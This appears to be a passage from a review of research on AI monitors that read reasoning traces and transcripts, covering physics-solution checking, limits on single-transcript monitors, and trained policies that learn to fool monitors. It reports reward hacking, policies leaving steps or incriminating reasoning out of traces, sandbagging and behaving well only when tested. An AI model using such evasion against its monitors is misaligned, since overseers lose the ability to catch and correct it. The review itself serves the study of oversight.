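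But a mathematical error is always somewhere in the solution, while evidence of misconduct may be missing from the reasoning trace, as it mostly was on Yan and Hewitt's comparison task. The gains in mathematics are therefore likely to overstate what extra compute can do for a monitor that reads only the reasoning.

The standard for judging misconduct is also less clear than for checking algebra, because whether an unusual action is misconduct depends on what the agent was supposed to do. More reasoning can help a monitor find a fault, but it can also lead the monitor to excuse it, as GPT-5 did at high effort in METR's experiment. The models that Mazdarani and Toxtli tested made the opposite mistake of rejecting valid solutions because they were unfamiliar. A monitor could likewise wrongly flag an agent that finishes its task in a legitimate but unexpected way.

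The most important difference is that honest mistakes do not adapt to the checker, but even simple selection can expose errors a checker misses. Kim and colleagues had one small checker, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, pick the best answer from groups of different sizes. It was right 40.2% of the time with two answers but only 35.5% with 64, which is worse than the 38.2% from taking a single answer without checking. None of the answers was an attempt at deception, but larger groups contained more wrong answers that the checker rated highly. The reasoning checkers showed no such decline, but Kim and colleagues gave them at most eight answers to choose from, too few to show how they would perform under stronger selection.

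Training a policy against a checker applies much stronger selection than choosing among 64 answers. Trębacz, in a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, warns that the checks made by OpenAI's reviewer could be gamed and that developers could rely on it too much. The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so writer and reviewer may share blind spots that no amount of rereading would reveal. OpenAI watches for this by comparing how often engineers change their code in response to a comment. They did so for 46% of comments on code written entirely by its coding agent and 53% of comments on code written by people. OpenAI considers these rates similar enough to suggest that oversight has not weakened. But the rates cover only the comments that the reviewer made, so they would not change if a policy learned to avoid the reviewer's attention.

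## Eight monitors checking physics solutions

Researchers testing a monitor often show it the correct answer to each problem. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes a monitor better at checking reasoning or only lets it compare conclusions. Their eight monitors ranged from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The monitors read 237 solutions to 79 hard physics questions. All the errors were unintentional, but some solutions reached the right answer despite a false step. These solutions resemble reward hacking in that the result looks acceptable and only the working can reveal the problem.

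### The solutions and their labels

The questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very difficult questions written by experts. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one solution to every question, in numbered steps. The models wrote these steps on request, so they may be tidier than the models' private reasoning.

Each solution has one label for whether its final answer is correct and another for its first false step, if there is one. A step is false if it makes an untrue claim about the problem, the physics, the mathematics or the solution's own earlier reasoning. Trying an approach and abandoning it is not an error, but a false claim made along the way is, even if the solution later corrects it. A gap in the argument is not an error by itself.

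Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions. Working separately from them, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 labelled all 237 in a five-round debate, although GPT-5.5 had written a third of the solutions. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. On solutions that both the physicists and the models had labelled, the two sides agreed on whether the final answer was correct 95.6% of the time and on whether there was an error 79.3% of the time. When both named a false step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% by chance. A monitor that picks a different step from the labelled one may therefore have a defensible reason.

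In the final labels, 130 solutions have a correct answer and no false step, 83 have a wrong answer, and 24 have a correct answer but a false step. About one in six solutions with correct answers thus contains a false step. The labels for these 24 are the least certain, because the lead author had to decide 16 of them himself.

Most of the false steps in these 24 solutions did little harm. The model later repaired eight of them or abandoned the line of reasoning they were in, seven were side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that didn't affect the answer. Only two solutions reached the right answer by luck. In one, part of the question was whether a resonance frequency rises or falls when a violin has a mute on its bridge. The model correctly answered that it falls, but its reason was that the amplitude decreases, when the actual cause is the added mass.

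### Detection without the answer

In the basic condition, the monitor received only the question and the complete solution. It reported whether there was an error, where the first one was, and its confidence that the solution contained one. The last column of the table (AUC) gives the probability that the monitor gave a higher confidence of error to a randomly chosen flawed solution than to a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging a solution.

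| Monitor | Flawed solutions caught | Clean solutions passed | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.2% | 7.8% | 52.5% | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.6% | 38.0% | 52.8% | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 34.3% | 73.6% | 54.0% | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.8% | 54.3% | 59.5% | 0.57 |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.6% | 83.7% | 63.2% | 0.64 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.9% | 89.9% | 64.4% | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.9% | 82.2% | 79.5% | 0.82 |
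| Claude Fable 5 | 72.6% | 96.1% | 84.4% | 0.90 |

More capable monitors generally detected errors better, and the two best were far ahead of the rest. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest catch rate only because it flagged 94.5% of all solutions. Its suspicion scores were no better than chance, so a different threshold would have helped little. The lead author accidentally consulted Fable 5 on about three disputed labels, but that is too few to explain Fable 5's advantage.

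Differences in test-time compute may explain part of the ranking. The prompt called for only a short structured verdict, so a model without a separate reasoning stage, such as Llama 3.3 70B, had to judge the solution without writing out any working. Kimi K3 did reason, but Yeadon and colleagues kept its thinking low to save money.

Kimi K3's result is surprising given how well it solves such questions. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, tested models on physics questions from the same collection after removing defective ones. Kimi K3 answered 73% correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 65%, but Gemini was a much better monitor. Kimi K3 could use tools, including web search, when solving the questions and Gemini could not, which may account for Kimi K3's higher score. Kimi K3's low thinking setting may also have made it a worse monitor. Yeadon and colleagues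 did not vary thinking time systematically, so their study can't show whether Kimi K3 would have improved with longer checking, as the mathematics checkers did.

Locating errors was harder than detecting them. On average, the monitors named the exact first false step in 26.1% of the 107 flawed solutions and missed 38.3% altogether. When they named the wrong step, it was more often too late than too early. Uncertain labels partly explain the low rate of exact matches, which rose to 38.2% on the 19 solutions where the physicists, the AI debate and the final label all gave the same step.

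A monitor can't locate an error in a solution it marks as correct, so Kimi K3 could have located at most 39% of the errors and Fable 5 at most 73%. Yeadon and colleagues discuss location mainly through averages over the eight monitors, so it is less clear how much of the more capable monitors' advantage in detection carried over to finding the step with the error.

Some monitors read solutions by a model from their own company, and Gemini 3.1 Pro read its own. If related models share blind spots, these monitors should have caught fewer errors in such solutions. The differences were small and inconsistent, but the samples were too small to reveal a difference of less than about 20 percentage points.

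### Reading one step at a time

A monitor that has to stop an agent before it acts can't wait until the reasoning is finished. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) describes a monitor that runs alongside the policy and checks each step as the policy writes it. The added delay is at most the time the policy takes to write one step.

Yeadon and colleagues imitated this arrangement by revealing each solution one step at a time. After each step, the monitor decided whether that step introduced the first error, and a solution counted as flagged if the monitor flagged any of its steps. Average balanced accuracy was 61.4%, compared with 63.7% when monitors saw whole solutions, and the rate at which they located the first error exactly fell from 26.1% to 19.6%.

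DeepSeek V4 Flash passed 17.8% of clean solutions, the lowest share of any monitor, and Fable 5 passed 96.7%, the highest. False alarms add up over a solution's steps. If a clean solution has ten steps and a monitor's errors are independent, these pass rates mean that Fable 5 wrongly flags about 0.3% of steps and DeepSeek V4 Flash about 16%.

But the lower average score came mostly from missed errors. The monitors missed 42.2% of flawed solutions when reading step by step, up from 38.3%, while the averages imply that they passed about 65% of clean solutions in both conditions. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that monitors use the ending as a clue, which they can't do while it is hidden. The test doesn't isolate this cause, because reading step by step also split up the text and required many separate decisions.

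By contrast, the mathematics checkers tested by Kim and colleagues did better when they judged each paragraph separately. However, they were all reasoning models, and several of the physics monitors were not. Judging steps separately may therefore help only if the monitor can reason enough about each one.

It also takes more compute. *VeryTrace* (2026), which describes another step-by-step checker, reports that the number of checks grows in proportion to the number of steps. If each check includes all the earlier steps, as in the physics test, the amount of text grows faster. For 12 steps of equal length, the monitor reads the equivalent of 78 steps (1 + 2 + … + 12). *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a way to limit this growth in mathematics by rewriting a proof as self-contained blocks, so that the text for each check doesn't grow with the length of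 the proof. With eight repeated runs, the method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof than the baseline.

### The effect of a trusted answer

In two further conditions, the monitors read whole solutions and also saw the reference answer. One prompt described the answer as unverified, while the other described it as known to be correct but warned that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step. Average balanced accuracy rose from 63.7% without the answer to 71.2% when it was described as unverified and 79.6% when it was described as correct. Compared with no answer, the answer described as correct raised the average catch rate from 61.9% to 83.6% and the share of clean solutions passed from 65.5% to 75.7%.

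The gain in the catch rate came entirely from solutions with a wrong answer, where the rate rose by 29.9 percentage points. On the 24 solutions with a right answer but a false step, it fell by 8.3 points (95% confidence interval from a fall of 19.6 to a rise of 3.0), so the trusted answer may not have done harm, but there is no sign that it helped. A wrong final answer proves that the solution contains an error, but when the final answer is right, a monitor can find the error only by checking the steps.

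A simple program that flags every solution whose answer differs from the reference, without reading any of the steps, would catch all 83 flawed solutions with wrong answers and miss the other 24. Its catch rate would be 83/107, or 77.6%, and it would flag none of the clean solutions, for a balanced accuracy of 88.8%. That is higher than the monitors' average with the trusted answer and higher than Fable 5's score without it.

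Giving monitors the trusted answer also hid differences in their capability. With it, Qwen3-32B caught 96.2% of the solutions with wrong answers, close to Fable 5's 98.8%. Without it, Qwen3-32B barely did better than chance over the whole set.

The answer did help the monitors locate errors, raising the rate of exact location from 26.1% to 37.9%. The improvement remained after Yeadon and colleagues allowed for lucky guesses. But the monitors also named a step after the first error more often. They may have been working backwards from the wrong conclusion, though the study doesn't establish this.

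Monitors achieved their highest rate of exact location, 41.8%, when they gave a verdict, then saw the trusted answer and could revise their verdict. Of the solutions they had initially passed, they later flagged 93.8% of those with wrong answers but only 18.0% of the flawed ones with right answers. They also withdrew some correct alarms when they saw that the final answer was right. More capable monitors tended to be better at withdrawing false alarms while keeping correct ones, but this pattern rests on few cases.

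### Swapping the answer

These comparisons involve different solutions, which might differ in other ways. Yeadon and colleagues therefore kept each solution fixed and changed only the answer that the prompt described as known to be correct. They used seven of the monitors, leaving out Kimi K3 because they could not switch off its random variation.

A question that Ansari and colleagues examined makes a convenient example. Two observers see four stars at different angles, and the question asks for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. The correct derivation ends with

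1 / (1 + √2/2) = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.59

The collection's reference answer, −√2 (about −1.41), was wrong because of an error in the final arithmetic. Suppose a solution sets up the ratio correctly in steps 1 to 5 and makes the same error in step 6.

When the prompt gives the true answer, 2 − √2, a monitor will probably flag the solution because it ends differently. In the first test, the prompt instead gives the solution's own wrong answer, −√2, as correct. A monitor that checks the steps should still flag the solution, because the slip is still in step 6 and the result is impossible (1 − cos θ is never negative). But on the 82 wrong-answer solutions in this test, the share that monitors flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower with the matching false answer than with the true one, and 38.9 points lower than with no answer.

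Some monitors passed solutions whose errors they had already found. In 177 cases, a monitor had named the exact first false step without a reference answer. The monitors passed 98 of these cases when given the matching false answer, and 2 when given the true answer.

The second test uses a clean solution. In the example, step 6 now correctly gives 2 − √2, but the prompt again gives −√2 as the correct answer. In the experiment, the false answer came from another model's failed attempt at the same question. Across 50 clean solutions, the share that monitors flagged rose by 58.0 percentage points. In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor flagged a step in the reasoning rather than the conclusion. In the example, it might report a mistake in step 3, which is correct.

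The table shows each monitor's changes in percentage points. The monitors are again ordered from lowest to highest balanced accuracy.

| Monitor | Flawed solutions flagged, matching false answer instead of true answer | Flawed solutions flagged, matching false answer instead of no answer | Clean solutions flagged, conflicting false answer instead of true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −19.5 | −18.3 | +20.8 |
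| Qwen3-32B | −56.1 | −23.2 | +45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −74.4 | −24.4 | +72.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −81.5 | −58.5 | +66.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | −79.3 | −26.8 | +72.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −72.0 | −57.3 | +63.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −78.7 | −64.1 | +65.8 |

Even the more capable monitors caught far fewer errors when given the matching false answer. Fable 5 flagged 19.2% of the flawed solutions, down from 83.3% with no answer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 26.8%, down from 84.1%. Both rates were lower than any other monitor's rate without an answer. They had further to fall because these two monitors had caught so many errors on their own, while DeepSeek V4 Flash's rate changed little because it flagged almost every solution with or without the answer.

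The monitors had some reason to rely on the reference answer, since the prompt described it as correct and a solution that reaches a correct answer is more likely to be sound. The tests therefore measure how heavily the verdicts depend on that answer and don't predict how monitors would perform with reliable answers. But reference answers are often unreliable. Yeadon and colleagues found that 16 of the 99 they reviewed closely were wrong or physically defective, and they used corrected versions in their experiment. Ansari and colleagues found defects in 86 of 202 physics questions from the same collection, though their count includes ambiguous or incomplete questions.

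An earlier study found that false reference solutions mislead models that mark physics work. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) averaged five models' marks for answers to 1,151 school and textbook questions. The average error was 12.7% of the available marks without a reference solution, 8.3% with a correct one and 31.6% with a false one.

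However, models don't always defer to the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told models to grade answers to factual questions against the reference they received, then replaced some references with false ones. When the replacement was an unrelated answer to a science question, GPT-4o often relied on its own knowledge, and its grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. It followed plausible replacements more often, and GPT-5 followed nearly all of them. The false answers in the physics tests were real attempts by strong models at hard questions, so they probably looked plausible, which may be why the monitors accepted them readily.

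### Measuring a monitor's own ability

A monitor can therefore score higher by comparing conclusions, without getting any better at checking arguments. The clearest evidence is the 154 solutions with right answers, where comparing conclusions can't separate flawed solutions from clean ones. On these, the monitors' average balanced accuracy was 58.6% without the trusted answer and 59.7% with it. Anyone who looked only at the overall rise of 15.9 points would greatly overestimate how much the monitors had improved at checking reasoning.

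The same problem can distort comparisons between monitors. A small model with the reference answer may outscore a large one without it, and giving both models the answer may hide a real difference between them. Yeadon and colleagues recommend testing monitors without the answer and reporting results separately for solutions whose conclusion reveals the error and those where it doesn't. They also recommend measuring whether the monitor finds the step that contains the error. Swapping the reference answer is another easy check, because a large change in the verdicts shows that they depend on it.

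A deployed monitor rarely has an answer key, but it may see other signs of success, such as passed tests. If it takes these as evidence that the work is sound, it could miss an agent that tampered with the tests. The physics study doesn't test this, and none of its solutions came from a model trying to evade a monitor, so its catch rates don't carry over to deliberate misconduct.

### Correct answers with invalid reasoning

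A monitor that relies on the conclusion will miss more errors the more often right answers come with faulty reasoning. Checking the reasoning by hand is slow, and the physics labels show that experts disagree. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used computer-generated grade-school mathematics problems because a program can check every step of their solutions. They trained a small language model, with 124 million parameters, only on valid solutions of up to 15 operations, then tested it on longer problems.

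| Operations needed | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Invalid traces with no fault visible in the trace alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 78.1% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 51.2% |

The last column covers only traces with correct answers. These traces are well formed and their arithmetic is right, so a checker has to compare them with the problem to find the fault. In one example, a quantity is defined as 7 more than the number of organs in an owl, but the model adds 7 to the number of cells in an owl instead. Both counts happen to be 0, so every later result is still correct.

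Such coincidences are unusually common in these problems because all the arithmetic is modulo 23, which leaves only 23 possible values, and about 15% of the answers are 0. At 23 operations, most traces with a wrong input still led to the right answer, either because the wrong input had the same value as the right one or because the model later multiplied the error by zero. The 31.6% is therefore a poor guide to how often this happens in other kinds of work, and the researchers warn against applying results from such a small model to frontier systems. The increase with difficulty is more informative. A correct answer became weaker evidence of valid reasoning as the problems grew longer, even though nobody had trained the model to hide anything and every trace in its training data was valid.

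Puduppully and colleagues also trained a model on solutions in which the first 30% of the sentences were scrambled. None of its traces passed the checker, but it correctly answered 43.5% of problems with 20 operations, compared with 18.0% for a model trained to answer without a trace. Written reasoning can therefore help a model reach its answer even when the text isn't a correct derivation that a monitor could follow. This limits the argument that monitors can rely on the trace when a task requires written reasoning.

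## Nine monitors and a fault that one transcript may not show

In the grade-school problems that Puduppully and colleagues used, a checker could find a hidden fault by comparing the trace with the problem. For some faults, even the problem and the complete transcript aren't enough. *The Oversight Gap*, a preprint by Xin Xu of Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of an assistant that serves many customers from the same system. A customer asks for the delivery address on their account, and the assistant gives one. If a software error has mixed in another customer's data, the reply is a serious leak, but it may look exactly like a correct one to a monitor that sees only the request and the reply.

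The reply is a leak because it depends on the other customer's data. Someone can test for this by changing that data and running the same request again. If the address in the reply changes too, it came from the wrong account. Computer scientists call a requirement that one customer's data must not affect another's reply a 2-safety hyperproperty, because showing a violation takes two runs. Xu argues that several faults AI monitors look for have the same form, including behaving differently when someone is watching, deliberately underperforming on a test, and agreeing with whatever opinion the user expressed.

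### A ceiling for every monitor

Some leaks are easy to see, such as when the assistant states that the delivery address is "O+", which is a blood type. Xu uses total variation distance (TV) to measure how far the transcripts of clean and faulty runs differ. For any collection of transcripts, the share of clean runs that fall into it can be compared with the share of faulty runs that do, and TV is the largest such difference. It is 0 if clean and faulty runs produce the same transcripts equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same transcript.

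No monitor that reads a single transcript can exceed this balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2

The proof is short:

1. Let A be the collection of all transcripts that the monitor approves. Let P₀(A) be the share of clean runs that fall into A, and P₁(A) the share of faulty runs that do.
2. The monitor then passes a share P₀(A) of clean runs and catches a share 1 − P₁(A) of faulty ones.
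3. Balanced accuracy is the average of these two shares, which is 1/2 + (P₀(A) − P₁(A))/2.
4. TV is the largest such difference for any collection, so P₀(A) − P₁(A) can't exceed it.

The ceiling also applies to a monitor whose verdicts are partly random, because its balanced accuracy is an average of the balanced accuracies of monitors with fixed verdicts. A monitor reaches the ceiling if it approves exactly the transcripts that are more common in clean runs than in faulty ones.

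Suppose that 40% of leaks state a value of the wrong kind, such as a blood type for an address, and the other 60% state a plausible one. TV is then 0.4, and the ceiling on balanced accuracy is 70%. The best monitor blocks every reply with the wrong kind of value and approves the rest, so it catches 40% of leaks and passes every clean reply. If it also blocked half of the plausible replies at random, it would catch 70% of leaks but pass only 50% of clean replies, and its balanced accuracy would drop to 60%. The ceiling ranges from 50%, the same as guessing, when every leak looks plausible (TV = 0) to 100% when every leak states a value of the wrong kind (TV = 1).

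The proof holds however the monitor reaches its verdict. A more capable model, longer reasoning, repeated readings or a debate between several models can't raise the limit if they work from the same transcript. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) proves a related result for agents that work through many iterations. If clean and compromised episodes look the same to the monitor, its catch rate equals its false positive rate, even if it stores or reprocesses the transcript. The monitor needs evidence from outside the transcript, and it can prevent harm only if it checks that evidence before the agent's action takes effect.

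To compare real monitors with the ceiling, researchers need to know TV, which they usually can't measure in deployment. Xu therefore built a test that sets TV in advance, using 40 personal fields with four interchangeable values each. In each trial, a program picks two of a field's four values and flips a coin to decide which belongs to the user and which to the other customer. Clean and faulty runs then show every value equally often, so TV is exactly 0. To raise TV, the program takes a chosen share of the leaked values from a different field.

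An earlier version of the test used pairs of values that Xu wrote by hand. Two frontier language models certified that nobody could detect the leak from a single transcript in any of the 40 fields. But a simple statistical test found a pattern that both models had missed. In 25 of the 28 pairs that had a natural order, the other customer's value was the larger, higher or later one, so a monitor could beat chance by flagging large values. Fixing this overturned three of Xu's findings.

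### Evidence that the monitors did not use

The nine monitors ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. At TV = 0 they all scored about 50%, the best possible result. At TV = 1 they averaged 60.9%, and the best reached 70%. A 20-line program scored 100% by checking whether the value was on the list for the requested field.

Xu detected no relationship between the monitors' capability and their distance from the ceiling. The rank correlation was 0.15, and with only nine models the test could have detected only a strong relationship. Several of the more capable models were among the worst because they gave nearly the same verdict every time. In METR's grid and the physics study, more capable monitors generally did better, so Xu's result doesn't show that capability is irrelevant. Also, none of the nine models is close to the strongest models of 2026.

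The ceiling divides a monitor's errors into two parts. The gap between 100% and the ceiling is due to missing information, which no monitor can make up for. The gap between the ceiling and the monitor's score is due to information the monitor had but didn't use. At TV = 0.4, for example, the ceiling is 70%, so a monitor that scores 55% loses 30 points to missing information and 15 to unused information.

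The program had one advantage over the models, which was a list of valid values for each field. Xu therefore allows for a third cause, that the monitor lacks the knowledge to recognise evidence that is in the transcript. In a control test, the leaked value was always the same one of the field's four plausible values. Someone who knew which one could catch every leak, but general knowledge about addresses would not help.

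| Leaked value | Ceiling | Models' average | Main cause of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible and chosen at random (TV = 0) | 50% | About 50% | The transcript contains no evidence |
| Plausible and secretly designated (TV = 1) | 100% | 49.8% | Monitors can't know which value to look for |
| From a different field (TV = 1) | 100% | 60.9% | Monitors don't use what they know |

Adding one instruction recovered much of the unused information. The instruction was to check whether the stated value was the right kind for the requested field, and to block the reply if it wasn't. On the seven models that Xu compared, average balanced accuracy at TV = 1 rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap to the ceiling. At TV = 0, where an improvement would have meant that the test contained an accidental clue, it went from 50.3% to 49.2%.

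The instruction may have both reminded the monitors to look for a mismatch and helped them interpret it. The original prompt contained only a description of the model as an isolation and privacy monitor and a question about whether the session was safe to release. A monitor could detect that "O+" isn't an address and still approve the reply as a harmless glitch. Under the added rule, such a mismatch means a leak. A developer can write a rule like this only after working out what the fault would look like.

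Xu also capped verdict-only replies at 40 tokens, which left the monitors almost no room to reason in writing. Longer reasoning can't help at TV = 0, but at TV = 1 it might have helped some monitors detect the mismatch and infer what it meant. We can therefore learn little from this experiment about the effect of test-time compute when the transcript contains evidence.

Even with the instruction, the monitors remained 16.2 points below the ceiling. Xu does not explain this gap, but missing knowledge may account for some of it. The fields include numbers, dates and identifiers, and a monitor might accept a date from one field as a date in another.

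Agent transcripts provide separate evidence that access to information isn't enough. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents carry out workflow tasks and recorded what they did. A language model acting as judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the full grading system found, and it missed the same 12 when given the complete audit logs. The grading system found them with fixed rules that check the agent's actions against a list of forbidden ones. Those rules also define what counts as a violation, so the comparison favours them, but the judge still failed to use evidence it had been given.

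Telling a monitor what to check is less reliable when the policy can adapt. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to solve equations such as 32u + 4 = 3044 while convincing a monitor that the policy's answer would be wrong. The policy learned to leave steps out of its trace. Adding a line to the monitor's prompt to warn it about missing steps made it much harder to fool, but after much longer training the policy still fooled it in 90% of cases.

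### Supplying a second run

At TV = 0, a monitor can improve only if it receives more evidence. Xu tested this by giving monitors a second run of the same request with the other customer's data changed. Some monitors also received a comparison rule, which was to block the reply if the stated value differed between the runs and approve it otherwise. In another test with six models, the monitor received the customer's true stored value instead of a second run.

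| What the monitor had | Balanced accuracy without the rule | Balanced accuracy with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% (imagining the second run) |
| Two actual runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The true stored value | 68.2% | 100% |

Monitors needed both the evidence and the rule. Without the rule, one model scored 49% even though it had the correct value to compare with. With the rule but no second run, monitors had to predict the second run's value. They were right only 1.2% of the time, mostly because they repeated the value they had already seen. Random guessing among the four values would be right 25% of the time.

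Xu let monitors reply that they could not verify a case. This was the only correct reply, but they gave it only 12.6% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B approved 98% of the leaks, and Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the clean sessions. A developer who saw only the verdicts could not tell that the monitors lacked the evidence to decide.

More compute does help if it goes into running the policy again, because each run adds evidence that rereading the old transcript can't. With two runs, the other customer's new value matches the old one in a quarter of cases, and the leak goes unnoticed. A perfect comparison catches the other 75% of leaks with no false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of 87.5%. With four runs, all the values match in only 1 of 64 cases, and balanced accuracy rises to 99.2%. In tests where the assistant also varied its wording, monitors that compared only the stated value scored 88.4%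 with two runs, 99.3% with four and 99.8% with eight.

### Innocent differences between runs

Two runs can also differ harmlessly because language models vary their wording. This limits what a second run can reveal, since the monitor has to separate these differences from the ones that matter. Xu tested replies that mentioned in passing a second personal detail that could also leak.

| What the monitor compared | Leaks caught in the requested value | Leaks caught in the passing detail | Clean sessions flagged |
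|---|---|---|---|
| Only the requested value | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| The whole reply | 100% | 90.4% | 75.7% |

Neither choice is usable if leaks can appear anywhere. Xu derives a formula for monitors that compare two runs and raise an alarm if any part under watch differs. Let P be the chance that a leak falls in one of the watched parts, and β the chance that none of them changes innocently. Then

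balanced accuracy = (1 + P × β) / 2

Suppose a reply has ten parts, a leak is equally likely to be in any of them, and each part changes innocently 20% of the time. If the monitor watches four parts, P is 0.4 and β is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, so its balanced accuracy is only 58%. Watching four or five parts gives the best result. Watching all ten lowers balanced accuracy to 55%, because the extra false alarms outweigh the extra catches. A developer can do better by comparing things that rarely change without a reason, such as the address rather than the wording around it.

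Xu repeated the main test in other settings. In one, the fault was agreeing with the user's opinion, and the second run reversed that opinion. Monitors given one run again scored about 50%. Given two runs and the rule, they averaged 83.9%, with models ranging from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o did worse with the rule (89%) than without it (99%). In simulated agent sessions of up to 64 turns, two of the seven models lost up to 39 points as the sessions grew longer, while the others held steady or improved.

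Another test used a real security flaw in a production server's software, which let one user receive another's stored data. The monitors averaged 51.0% with one run, 63.5% with two, and 92.6% with two runs and the rule. The personal details were still invented and no real agent took part, so these tests show that the method can work but give little evidence of how often it would in practice. The overseer must also be able to rerun the system with altered data, and a system that recognises the test might behave well only during it.

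### What a reasoning trace can add

None of these transcripts included a reasoning trace, but the ceiling also applies to transcripts that do, because the proof doesn't depend on what a transcript contains. Adding the trace may raise TV and can't lower it, since a monitor could always ignore the trace. Suppose clean and faulty replies look identical, but the traces of 30% of faulty runs mention opening another customer's record and no clean run's trace does. Then TV is at least 0.3, and the ceiling is at least 65%.

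In the delivery address example, the trace would probably not help. The error is in the software around the model, so the model would treat the wrong address as correct and write nothing suspicious. A model that deliberately underperforms on a test is more likely to reason about doing so, though it may not write that reasoning down.

Anwar and colleagues calculate how much a trace can improve the accuracy of an ideal monitor, one that knows exactly how often the policy hacks after each trace. Suppose a policy hacks in 60% of its runs on a prompt. Without the trace, the ideal monitor flags every run and is right 60% of the time. Now suppose half of the traces lead to a hack 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. With the trace, the monitor flags only the runs in the 90% half and is right 80% of the time overall, a gain of 20 percentage points.

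If a practical monitor wrongly predicts honest work after every trace, it passes every run and is right only 40% of the time, even though the evidence in the traces is the same.

For a trace to help even an ideal monitor, it has to reveal something about the output that the prompt doesn't. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the trace may reveal the wrong things. With X for the prompt, Z for the trace, O for the output and Y for whether the output is a hack,

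I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

The trace's information about the output thus consists of information about the hack, I(Y; Z | X), and information about everything else, such as the choice of algorithm. The information about the hack can be zero even when the policy could not have done the task without its trace. Accidental faults raise a similar problem. In one of the paper's examples, the trace describes a correct recursive algorithm, but whether the program crashes depends on a detail that the policy chooses only when it writes the code. The same theory explains what Bürger and colleagues found in medical diagnosis, where models needed their traces but rarely mentioned the influence of the patient's sex.

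Anwar and colleagues also calculate how much information a trace must contain for a monitor to reach a given accuracy. If hacks and honest runs are equally common, one full bit is enough to tell them apart with certainty. An accuracy of 70% requires at least 0.12 bits, 90% requires 0.53 bits, and 99% requires 0.92 bits. A trace with only weak evidence of a hack may therefore be enough to select sessions for review but not to reach a reliable verdict.

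In their training experiments, practical monitors fell far below the ideal. The table gives end-of-training results for policies trained only on the flawed task reward and for policies also rewarded for the monitor's approval.

| Task | Training reward | Hacking rate | Monitor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Task only | 95.7% | 92.5% |
| Programming | Task and monitor's approval | 72.0% | 28.5% |
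| Mathematics | Task only | 99.1% | 31.9% |
| Mathematics | Task and monitor's approval | 96.9% | 6.4% |
| Lean | Task only | 85.1% | 16.0% |
| Lean | Task and monitor's approval | 98.4% | 0.8% |

These figures are plain accuracy, not balanced accuracy, so they depend heavily on how often the policy hacks. The mathematics policy hacks in 99.1% of runs, so a monitor that flagged every run without reading any traces would be 99.1% accurate. The real monitor's accuracy was 67 points lower. On programming, the monitor scored 92.5%, while flagging every run would have scored 95.7%. The figures show that the monitors misjudged these policies, but they don't measure how much evidence the traces contained.

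In mathematics, the monitors seem to have failed mostly because they mispredicted the policy's output. One problem was to work out how much of a melting snowball remains. The policy's trace ended with the conclusion that half was left, but its answer was −50, because the flawed checker accepted any negative number. The trace gave a monitor little basis for predicting that answer, though a monitor that also saw the answer would probably have recognised the hack. Anwar and colleagues call this an information gap.

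The researchers also estimated I(O; Z | X), but these estimates can't show how close the monitors came to the theoretical limit, because they measure information about the whole output rather than the hack and are only lower bounds. For the mathematics policy trained on the task reward alone, the estimate was −0.116 nats, although true mutual information is never negative. On programming, replacing the Qwen monitor with Llama 3.1 8B produced a similar pattern, but the two models are close in size, so this doesn't show how a much more capable monitor would have performed.

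## GPT-6 Astra and what more capable models leave unwritten

In Anwar and colleagues' experiments, small policies lost evidence from their traces during training. OpenAI reports a similar loss in a commercial model, GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026 as its most capable yet. Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information there.

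### Astra under three monitors

OpenAI measured monitorability by the catch rates of three monitors. The first saw only the inputs and the trace. The second, an action-only monitor, saw the inputs, the outputs, and the tool calls with their results. The third, a full-context monitor, saw both the trace and the actions. In some tests, OpenAI did nothing to influence what Astra revealed. In others, which it calls adversarial, it pushed Astra to evade the monitors.

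Monitorability fell even without that push. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's full-context monitorability was significantly lower than Sol's at most output lengths. Astra tends to use fewer tokens, and a short trace gives a monitor less to find, but brevity can't fully explain a gap that usually remains when the two models write the same amount. The drop was concentrated in tests involving destructive actions, sabotage and health questions. On some other tests, Astra was about as easy to monitor as Sol.

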